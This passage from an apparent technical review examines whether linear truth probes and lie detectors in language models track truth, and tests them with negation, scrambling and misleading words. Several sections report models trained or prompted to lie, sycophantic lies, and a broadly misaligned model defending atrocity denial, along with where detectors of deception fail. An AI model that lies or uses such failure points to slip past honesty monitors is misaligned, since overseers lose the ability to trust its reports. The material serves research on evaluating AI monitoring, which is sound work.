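They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues designed to find truth without labels. It takes pairs of a statement and its negation and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

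(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. The probes satisfied both conditions well but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Properties other than truth can also satisfy both conditions. For example, a probe that gives 1 to whatever most people believe and 0 to its negation would have a loss of exactly zero.

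The same worry applies to probes trained with labels. Researchers can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of, which tend to be easy to verify and widely accepted. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might have learned instead of truth, such as being true and containing no negation, or being commonly believed. More careful training data can rule out some of these properties but not all, because researchers can't reliably label the controversial statements that would separate truth from common belief.

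### How a truth direction can exist and the probe still fail

Marks and Tegmark suggest how a truth direction could exist despite failures on negation. Suppose a model represents truth along (1, 1) and another feature, such as how familiar a pairing of city and country is, along (−1, 1). Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let f be 1 for a familiar pairing and −1 for an unfamiliar one. The activation is then t(1, 1) + f(−1, 1).

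| Statement | t | f | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb is in Croatia | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| Zagreb is in Japan | −1 | −1 | (0, −2) |
| Zagreb is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | (2, 0) |
| Zagreb is not in Croatia | −1 | 1 | (−2, 0) |

A mass-mean probe trained on the first two statements has the direction (0, 4). It gives both negated statements a score of zero, so it does no better than chance on them. A probe trained on all four has the direction (2, 2), which aligns with truth, and scores every true statement 4 and every false one −4.

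If the familiarity feature is twice as strong, so that it lies along (−2, 2), the direction learned from the first two statements becomes (−2, 6). "Zagreb is not in Croatia" then scores 12 and "Zagreb is not in Japan" scores −12. The probe ranks negated statements backwards, much as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did.

In LLaMA-13B, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were roughly perpendicular, as in the table, while those for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer to other datasets. That result fits this explanation, but not one in which the model has only separate features for geography, translation and number size, and no truth direction.

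### True statements in strange wording

A researcher can also make a statement's wording improbable without changing its truth value. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* did this by adding typos, rearranging clauses in the style of Yoda, and translating the statements into French and Spanish. It measured improbability by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. In the OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occurred in those data.

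Probes tested on simple facts in Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The decline was about four times as steep on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and remained when the researchers used only questions the model answered correctly.

The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so a mismatch between training and test wording can't explain the decline. They conclude that models encode truth in a way that depends on familiar wording. If so, an ordinary truth probe may fail on strange sentences because the model encodes less information about their truth, even if the probe isn't partly measuring coherence. But some of the edits probably also removed information from the statements themselves. For example, a typo in the name of an obscure city may make it impossible to tell which city the statement is about.

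### A third label for invented towns and medicines

These experiments use only true and false statements, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third label, "neither", for statements that a model lacks the knowledge to accept or reject. They wrote these statements using names from their Markov-chain generator, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Their three datasets cover cities, medicines and word definitions, and include negated statements.

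Their probe, called sAwMIL, also drops the assumption that the signal sits in the last token. It treats a statement as a bag of token vectors, only a few of which matter. To find what distinguishes true statements, training goes as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the bags, and use it to find the tokens that most strongly mark a statement as true.
2. Label only those tokens as positive, provided they are in the part that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", this is "Latvia", because nothing before it is true or false.
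3. Fit a second linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for false statements and for "neither" statements. They then rescale each of the three scores z and convert them into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Finally, they apply conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to build a set of labels that includes the correct one with a chosen probability. A set with two labels means the probe is uncertain, and an empty set means the statement resembles none of the classes.

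The study tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its baselines were three kinds of two-way probe, including mass-mean probes, all able to abstain through conformal prediction. These probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. Three-way probes did much better, and sAwMIL transferred best to new subjects.

With sAwMIL, the directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent, not opposites. Their effective rank was 1.93, where 1 would mean a single axis and 2 would mean two fully independent ones. Moving activations along the sAwMIL "true" direction changed the probability of correct endings more than that of random ones, with a standardised effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the mass-mean direction.

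However, every statement labelled "neither" contains invented names and the others contain real ones, so the third classifier may simply detect unfamiliar strings. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented statements need checking against more natural cases. A statement such as "The city of Tuesday is located in arithmetic" would be one useful test, because its words are familiar but it has no clear truth value.

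### What a two-way probe does with a meaningless statement

A two-way probe labels every statement true or false by comparing its score to a threshold. It has to give one of these labels to the invented statement "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" whatever it measures, so the label alone isn't evidence that the probe tracks coherence. Letting the probe abstain helps only a little, because it will still confidently label an invented statement false whenever the statement's activation happens to lie as far along the probe's direction as those of ordinary falsehoods.

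The negated version of the statement is more informative. If the probe treats the claim about Staakess as a falsehood, it should score "Staakess is not located in Marbate" as true. If both get low scores, the probe may be tracking coherence, or it may be separating true statements from everything else, in which case both scores are right. Ordinary falsehoods help distinguish these explanations. A probe that tracks coherence should score invented statements below ordinary falsehoods such as "The city of Riga is located in Estonia", but a probe that separates true statements from everything else would not be expected to.

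### Invented places and fictional ones

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented entities with famous fictional ones, such as Gotham City. They used the same 16 models and the sAwMIL method, this time to separate true statements from all others. Then they relabelled either the invented or the fictional statements as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its predictions changed.

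The table also shows how far each kind of statement lies from true statements in activation space. This is the Wasserstein distance (how far one set of values would have to move to match another), averaged over dimensions and models.

| Subject | Distance from true: invented | Distance from true: fictional | Changed predictions: invented | Changed predictions: fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.58 | 2.28 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
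| Medicines | 0.44 | 1.30 | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| Word definitions | 0.33 | 1.41 | 40.6% | 8.2% |

For word definitions, most changes were from true to not true, even though the training set now had more statements labelled true. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference between invented and fictional statements to familiarity. In their view, Gotham City appears often in training data and models represent it as a distinct kind of thing, while a claim about an unknown town resembles a factual claim, but the model has no knowledge of the town.

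Their own control suggests that distance matters more than familiarity. They also relabelled random vectors as true, which changed only 2.8%, 4.2% and 7.3% of predictions in the three subjects. Random vectors are completely unfamiliar, but they lie far from true statements, as the fictional ones do. Invented statements lie close to both true and false ones, so a boundary that groups them with the true statements has to pass through a region dense with statements.

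Group size may also contribute. The word-definition data contain 3,500 invented statements and 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the "true" examples were invented. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the medicine data have fairly similar numbers of invented and fictional statements (1,000 and 804) and still show a large difference.

### Lie detectors tested against what usually goes with truth

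In 2026, several studies tested truth probes on what a model says in conversation rather than on isolated statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions as a helpful assistant and again as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant would normally say.

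In the first test, every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The second test puts both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests each set truth against one specific alternative:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples show wrong answers earning points under a scoring rule, which makes a wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one.
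- **Persona belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

The table gives the AUROC of selected probes in Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank falsehoods above truths.

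| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
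| The researchers' new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on factual statements passed the likelihood test perfectly, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark's earlier result. But it almost always ranked a false statement in the right brackets above a true statement in the wrong ones. Only one of the published probes in the study passed this bracket test, and it had ranked answers backwards on another test.

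The researchers conclude that the probes track compliance with instructions. In support of this, "(13)" is true but a bad answer to the request, so a probe might be responding to how correct the answer is overall. But the probes cannot simply track compliance in general, because the scoring rule in the likelihood test rewards the false answer, and two of the published probes in the table still ranked it below the true one every time.

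The new training set adds questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer wrongly, and labels both the right and wrong answers by their factual truth. Perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising. The score of 0.976 with a shared character prompt is better evidence, although other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

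### What role-play does to a truth score

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested whether a probe starts to classify a character's false beliefs as true. It compared falsehoods that a historical figure would have accepted with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an aether transmits light. Since the statements in both groups are false, any difference in how the probe classifies them must come from something other than truth.

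The researchers scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak in character raised the scores of accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, and a more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.124. The largest rise was 0.28, for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible, in a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad examples.

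When challenged, the misaligned model also defended its falsehoods 56% of the time, compared with 14.2% for models fine-tuned to play a character. The researchers therefore interpret ordinary role-play as a change in the model's output, and misalignment as a change in what it represents as true.

The small rise under role-play is some evidence that the probe doesn't track how likely the model is to assert something, because a model playing Darwin is much more likely to assert that the aether exists. However, prompting and fine-tuning favoured falsehoods the character would accept over matched ones for all 15 characters, so the role has some effect on the probe. The result for the misaligned model is harder to interpret because its training probably made it both more accepting of such statements and more likely to assert them.

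### Truth and the answer the situation calls for

*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses no everyday facts. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical in ally conversations, so a probe trained only on those could be measuring either. They are opposites in rival conversations, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the true bit there must have an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

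In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still easy to read from the activations, although the near-zero score might have suggested that the model had learned to hide it.

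Training on allies doesn't always produce a probe for the prescribed answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes still detected the true bit, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Small changes in the training conversations also affected how probes scored with rivals. For one version of the system prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe carried over from another version scored 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally conversation correctly.

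The mixed probe may have succeeded simply by reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe on another Gemma-2-9B model again reached 1.000, but only in deeper layers, so it wasn't just reading a copied word. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the lying Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The information was therefore available in the model, but there is no evidence from this experiment that this direction controlled the answer.

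### One truth direction or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes transfer between five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred in Llama 3.3 70B and also worked on some existing tests of deception. But they scored close to chance, about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

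The probes did equally poorly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this test, a true statement counts as a lie because it violates the user's expectation. A probe for literal truth should therefore score near 0 and a probe for the expected answer near 1, but these probes scored 0.55.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that there is a general truth direction alongside more specific ones, and that training on one dataset fails to find it. But the joint probe can't be measuring literal truth alone, since true statements count as lies in one of its datasets. It may be measuring something closer to whether an answer is honest in its context.

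They could predict transfer between two probes from their directions a and b, using

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula gives exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, which makes its success less mysterious. It would also be a convenient way to measure how much a truth probe overlaps with one of Lepori and colleagues' anomaly vectors on a given test set.

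Studies differ in how they label statements about fiction. Ying and colleagues label "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and their probes transfer from ordinary facts to such statements. Dies and colleagues label statements about fictional places as neither true nor false, so a probe that scores the Frodo statement as true would be wrong by their labels.

### Truth, likelihood or commitment

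The evidence that probes track truth comes from transfer between unrelated subjects and from interventions. For instance, Marks and Tegmark moved activations along their truth directions and made models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. Their likelihood probe and the stress test's likelihood results make it hard to explain the best of these probes by probability alone.

The argument that truth probes track surface familiarity rests on how easily irrelevant changes affect their results. Typos and word order affect truth scores, and Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that meaningless context often does too. They gave models a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", before a statement such as "The children are wet". Then they replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence and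 compared the statement's score with its score when it appeared alone. The two scores should have matched, but they often differed, by an amount that depended on the layer, the model and the data. Probability isn't necessarily the cause, though, since random characters could disturb the activations in many ways.

A third possibility is that probes track the answer the model is committed to giving. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, reported their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Reported confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while adjusted token probabilities tracked correctness. Commitment and correctness can therefore be separate signals. A probe trained on cases where the model answers honestly and correctly can't distinguish the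 two, as the game with allies and rivals shows.

Larger models may not resolve this question. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and used the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. The detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models. A detector that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there.

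## Adversarial tests with misleading words, negation and scrambled order

Researchers also use altered sentences to test a model's outputs without examining its activations. They reverse the roles in a sentence, negate it, scramble it or add a misleading word, then check whether the model's prediction changes as it should. In this literature, "probe" often means such a prompt rather than a classifier trained on activations. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) calls the prompts behavioural probes and the classifiers representational probes, and Millière also treats them as separate kinds of evidence.

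Most of these tests date from 2018 to 2021 and used models far weaker than today's, so their results are poor evidence about current models. The designs are still useful, because a concept probe can make the same mistakes as a weak model.

### Reversed roles and negation

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took sentences from experiments on people and had two sizes of BERT predict the last word. One set includes sentences like "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served". Swapping "customer" and "waitress" keeps all the words but makes "served" an odd ending. The larger BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the natural order in 86.4% of cases, and the smaller one did so in 75.0%. But the differences were often tiny, and they exceeded 0.01 in only 43.2% of cases for the larger model and 31.8% for the smaller one. When people were asked to complete the sentences,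 the average difference was 0.233.

Ettinger also replaced one noun at a time with a vague word, "one" or "other". The larger BERT had the expected verb among its top five predictions for 37.5% of the original sentences, but for only about 20% when either noun was replaced. For the smaller BERT, the share fell only from 27.3% to 26.1% or 22.7%, depending on the noun, which suggests that this model mostly relied on one noun and ignored its relation to the other.

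The negation items came from the 1983 experiment on robins, birds and trees. Both models gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in all of the affirmative sentences ("A robin is a bird") and in none of the negative ones ("A robin is not a tree"). The word "not" seemed to have no effect on which ending they ranked higher. They did much better on a few negative sentences that people might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", where one model ranked the true ending higher 87.5% of the time and the other 100%. Ettinger suspects that such statements are more common in the training data. If so, BERT got them right because the true ending was also the familiar one, which is the same confound that affects truth probes.

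The 0% is also partly due to how the test defines success. Hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree", so a model that processed negation correctly could still give "bird" a higher probability than "tree". *Life after BERT (2022)* reused Ettinger's items to test other models, including left-to-right models, which can complete the items because the missing word always comes last.

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested negation on a larger scale by adding words like "not" to 42,867 fill-in-the-blank facts. BERT completed both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly", and gave it a slightly higher probability after "cannot". In the largest group of facts, the larger BERT model's top answer was the same with and without negation 45% of the time.

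They also trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus of sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It memorised most of the training sentences but completed only 20% of new ones correctly. After they fine-tuned it to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. The model could therefore learn the distinction, even though it had failed to use negation in its predictions. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so this doesn't show that the activations already contained the distinction. A probe on the model before fine-tuning would test this better.

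### Misleading words

In their second test, Kassner and Schütze put a distracting word, or misprime, before the question. For example, BERT completed "Talk? Birds can …" with "talk". They used only questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly and compared several kinds of distraction. The table shows the results for the largest group of facts.

| Text before "Munich is located in …" | Example | Fall in accuracy (points) |
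|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1 |
| The answer to another question of the same type | Somalia? | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | Prussia? | 59.9 |
| The same wrong answer, then 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? … Good to know. | 41.2 |

The random word serves as a control. It isn't a plausible answer, but it still lowers accuracy by 22 points, so only about 38 of the 60 points lost to "Prussia?" come from its being a tempting answer. A concept probe needs the same control, since its score may change merely because the input contains something extra.

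A misleading word can also be part of the sentence, as in the parking-ticket pairs of *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. The hardest pairs contrast a ticket given "by the explorer", which is possible but unrelated to cars, with one given "by the brake". All 35 models failed on these pairs, and the failure also appeared in Mandarin. The models are newer than BERT and include Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo.

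Larger models did not solve the problem. The study followed ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Accuracy on the other comparisons generally rose with training, and the larger models finished with the best scores. But accuracy never rose above chance on the hardest pairs, where the larger models if anything got worse as training went on. In the BLOOM family, the three smallest models did better than the two largest.

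So the newer models distinguished typical events from impossible ones well, but related words still misled them when the possible event was unusual. This doesn't conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that average surprisal rises from improbable to impossible events, because the averages can be in the right order even if a model fails on the pairs designed to mislead it.

The result is limited evidence about current systems. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are all base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. All the impossible sentences put a lifeless thing in a role that needs a living one. The study also compared the probabilities of sentences, and a model could give the brake sentence a higher probability but still answer correctly if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

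### Scrambled order

Scrambling a sentence keeps its words but destroys its grammar and most of its meaning. Three studies tested BERT-family models, fine-tuned for particular tasks, on scrambled sentences. One common task is natural language inference, in which the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) sorted the words of the second sentence alphabetically. "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa's answer stayed the same in 79% of cases, with an average confidence of about 95%. Crowd workers judged 94% of the sorted sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the originals, so the sorting did destroy the meaning. Models trained only on scrambled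 sentences scored almost as well on normal sentences as models trained on normal ones, so high scores on these tasks can't depend much on word order.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) scrambled the words of one sentence in examples that models had classified correctly. On five tasks, 75% to 90% of the answers stayed the same. On one task, deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, the models were just as insensitive to a swap of two nouns, which turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The swapped question is still grammatical, so broken grammar can't explain the result.

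They measured sensitivity to word order as

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b),

where p is the percentage of answers that are still correct after scrambling and b is the percentage expected from guessing. A score of 0 means that scrambling changes nothing, and 1 means that accuracy falls to chance. The five tasks scored between 0.21 and 0.49, but a sixth, judging whether a sentence is acceptable, scored 0.99. Half of its original sentences were acceptable, and the models rejected nearly all of them after scrambling, as they should.

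All six tasks used the same three pretrained models, which could become sensitive to word order when the task required it. Their insensitivity on the other five tasks therefore came from what those tasks rewarded. BERT without fine-tuning also used word order. In one of Ettinger's tests, the larger BERT had to infer from a sentence about a kiss and a red mark that the next sentence was about lipstick. Shuffling the words of the first sentence cut its accuracy on such items from 35.3% to 17.4%.

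Insensitivity to word order isn't always a mistake. Pham and colleagues' sentiment classifier still rated "the film 's performances are thrilling" as positive with its words scrambled, and a person probably would too, because "thrilling" is enough to convey the tone. Scrambling is therefore a weak test for a probe of emotional tone, though it is a strong test for a probe of who did what to whom.

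The most quoted result comes from *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021), which scrambled each example 100 times, leaving no word in its original place. RoBERTa gave the correct answer to at least one scrambled version of 98.7% of the examples, although it had answered only 90.6% of the originals correctly. The 98.7% is less striking than it sounds, because a classifier that guessed at random among the three possible answers each time would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

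When RoBERTa had answered the original example correctly, it also answered an average of 70.7% of the scrambled versions correctly. Guessing would have scored about 33%, and a classifier that ignored word order completely would have scored 100%. Two human experts scored 58% and 38% on a sample of scrambled examples, but the sample contained only examples that RoBERTa had answered correctly, which exaggerates its advantage.

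Training models on scrambled text can make them more sensitive to word order. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about scrambled examples. Its accuracy on normal examples didn't fall, but the share of examples with at least one scrambled version that it classified correctly dropped from 98.4% to 32.8%. A model that gave the same answer to every scrambled example would also score about a third, so RoBERTa may have learned only to recognise scrambled text. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) increased models' sensitivity to word order by training them to label scrambled text as invalid. Adding scrambled sentences to a concept probe's training data carries the same risk, since the probe may learn to detect scrambling and still ignore word order in normal sentences.

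### Unfamiliar content with the logic intact

Other tests keep the grammar or logic of a sentence and remove its familiar content. "All blickets wug" contradicts "Some blickets don't wug" whatever the two invented words mean. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, trained four small neural networks to classify the logical relation between such sentences in an artificial language with words like "all", "some" and "not". The networks got 93% to 96% of new sentence pairs right when the nouns and verbs came from the training data. With new nouns and verbs, accuracy on direct contradictions like the blicket example ranged from 24% to 91%. With about nine times as much training data, it was still only 74% to 86%.

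The new words had no odd spelling or extra tokens. Each was a random vector from the same distribution used to initialise the ordinary words, so unusual word forms can't explain the failure. This is hard to do with a pretrained model, because training has already shaped the vectors of its familiar words. But researchers can still repeat the test with several sets of invented words, as this study did. Accuracy varied much more between sets of new words than between sets of familiar ones, although the logic was always the same, and testing only one set would not have revealed this.

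A similar test for grammar uses real words in meaningless sentences. In a sentence that begins "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", a model can choose "bark" over "barks" just because parks don't bark. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other? (2018)* gives this example and a version without the clue from meaning, "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy". Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, made such sentences by replacing every content word with a random one of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", and the model had to rank "finds" above "find".

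The tests used LSTMs, a type of network common before current architectures. On nonsense sentences, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.5% in Italian and from 81.0% to 74.1% in English. Italian speakers fell from 94.5% to 88.4% on the same task, almost as much as the network, so part of the loss reflects sentences that are hard for anyone. In the Italian phrase for "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", for example, the meaning doesn't help a reader decide whether the orchard or the rules are pedestrian. A researcher who sees a probe lose six points on nonsense needs a human baseline like this before concluding that the probe relied on meaning.

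The English average also combines two opposite changes. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause separated the subject from its verb, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when the sentence joined two verbs, as in the marriage equality example. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the rise to ambiguity in the originals, such as "if you have any questions or need", where the noun "needs" would also fit. There were only 41 original English sentences, so these figures are imprecise.

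### Applying the tests to a concept probe

These edits can catch an error that anomalous inputs miss. For example, a probe meant to detect whether a sentence reports that the nurse cooled something may have learned to detect only the word "chilled".

| Edit | Sentence | Correct label | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The nurse chilled the soup and the cook heated the tea. | 1 | 1 |
| Anomalous object | The nurse chilled the theorem and the cook heated the tea. | 1 | 1 |
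| Swapped verbs | The nurse heated the soup and the cook chilled the tea. | 0 | 1 |
| Negation | It is false that the nurse chilled the soup. | 0 | 1 |
| Scrambling | soup the the heated nurse tea the chilled and cook the | Undefined | 1 |

Unlike the theorem, swapping the verbs reveals the error, because it changes the label without changing the words. A test set therefore needs both edits that should change the score and edits that shouldn't. The scrambled sentence has no correct label, so a probe's output on it is hard to interpret unless the probe can abstain instead of returning 1 or 0.

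*Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings* (Wu and Ettinger, 2021) trained classifiers on a model's internal vectors, using sentences altered by word-preserving swaps. One swap turned "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike" into "A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man". To check that individual words weren't enough to identify the altered sentences, the study also trained a classifier on the average of fixed word vectors, which contains no information about order. This classifier performed at chance on all three kinds of swap. The check takes little compute, and researchers can run it on any set of paired sentences before testing a probe.

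They also trained classifiers on one kind of error and tested them on others, such as a misplaced adjective or a verb that didn't agree with its subject. The classifiers mostly failed on new kinds of error with three older models, but did better than chance with BERT and RoBERTa. This suggests that BERT and RoBERTa encode a more general signal that something is wrong, which could contaminate a probe for a more specific concept.

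Tests of a model's outputs can't replace tests of the probe itself. Wu and Ettinger note that a model's preference for the correct verb form doesn't show whether it encodes the presence of an error. A probe may also detect the wrong feature even when the model handles a sentence correctly. For example, an LSTM that correctly chooses "finds" in a nonsense sentence must have some information about grammatical number, but a number probe trained on ordinary sentences could still rely on which nouns usually go with which verbs.

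The output can also be wrong when the activations contain the right information, as with the sentences about the microscope and the traveler. Papadimitriou and colleagues' probes likewise identified the subject in sentences with swapped nouns, a kind of change that Pham and colleagues' classifiers mostly ignored. But internal measures aren't always more sensitive. Li found that output probabilities generally did better than an anomaly score from the internal layers, especially on violations of meaning and common sense. Testing both the model's output and the probe on the same altered sentences, and comparing the results pair by pair, is therefore worthwhile.

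## What a pass or a failure shows

Suppose a cooling probe is 98% accurate on ordinary sentences, but its accuracy falls to 65% when "yesterday" replaces the instrument. To conclude that the probe detects coherence, a researcher has to accept four premises:

1. The substitution left the concept unchanged. Otherwise, the new scores may be correct.
2. The model still encodes the concept in the strange sentence. Otherwise, no probe could find it.
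3. The fault lies in the probe's direction. Otherwise, a new threshold would restore the accuracy.
4. Nothing else that changed, such as word associations or the number of tokens, explains the loss.

Matched control words and placebo edits test the last premise. The other three need measurements of their own.

### Rival explanations of a failure

The table gives a measurement for separating each pair of explanations.

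| Possible explanations | Extra measurement | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| The probe detects coherence, or the concept changed | People label the strange sentences without seeing the originals | Same labels: coherence. Different labels: the concept changed |
| The probe detects coherence, or the model no longer encodes the concept | A new probe, trained on strange sentences of both classes | It works: coherence. It fails: the model |
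| The probe detects coherence, or the threshold is off | Scores for equally coherent sentences of a new length or style | Scores hold steady: coherence. They shift as much: the threshold |
| The concept changed, or the model no longer encodes it | People's labels | Different labels: the concept changed. Same labels: the model |
| The concept changed, or the threshold is off | The old probe's AUROC among the strange sentences | Near 0.5: the concept changed. High: the threshold |
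| The model no longer encodes the concept, or the threshold is off | The old probe's AUROC among the strange sentences | Near 0.5: the model. High: the threshold |

People's labels matter most for truth probes, since substitutions often change the truth value.

Computing the old probe's AUROC is the easiest check because it needs no new data. A probe's threshold often fails on new text even when the probe still ranks examples well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a threshold tuned on one style of medical writing did not transfer to another, even where AUROC did. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an extreme case in a model's own answers. The model's preference for one answer over the other ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.880, but it was positive every time, so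 the model always gave the same answer and was right half the time. Correcting a single offset raised accuracy to 81%.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) repaired a probe that detects whether a video model has seen enough evidence. Keeping the probe's direction unchanged and refitting its threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the gap to the best possible threshold. That figure makes the probe look better than it is. Only 13% to 29% of the cases were positive, so a probe that always answered "no" would have been at least 71% accurate. The AUROCs were moderate, between 0.65 and 0.76.

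A shifted threshold also doesn't rule out that the probe detects coherence. With a new threshold, the mixed probe, which scores T + 0.8N, would regain its accuracy on strange sentences but stay just as sensitive to coherence. The researcher therefore needs coherent sentences that differ in length or style as well.

A researcher can train a new probe on strange sentences to find out whether the model still encodes the concept. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* did this for truth, and the new probes also got worse as the wording became less familiar. The study then prompted the models to judge whether each statement was true. For simple facts in Llama 3.1 8B, these judgements deteriorated faster (a standardised slope of −0.64) than the probes (−0.43 and −0.46). The problem was therefore not just a weakness of the probes.

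In other cases, a probe fails even though the information is still there. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct transferred poorly to new tasks when the answers were long, but probes trained and tested on the same task still worked. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found both kinds of failure in models that were still training. In one experiment, new probes failed too, so the information was gone. In another, old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 training steps, but a linear map plus a constant, fitted to pairs of activations without labels, restored them in all nine cases.

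If a new probe works where the old one failed, the old one may have detected coherence, or the model may encode cooling along a different direction when a sentence is strange. The pattern of scores helps distinguish these explanations, because a probe that detects coherence should show drift, whereas a change in the concept's direction could lower retention without causing drift.

Drift shows that the probe responds to something in the strange sentences, but it may not be responding to their probability. Lu tested whether probability explained why the correctness probes favoured answers the model endorsed. This was plausible because average log-probability often distinguished the endorsed wrong answers from the rejected correct ones. But all eight effects remained after Lu adjusted for log-probability and answer length.

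### Rival explanations of a pass

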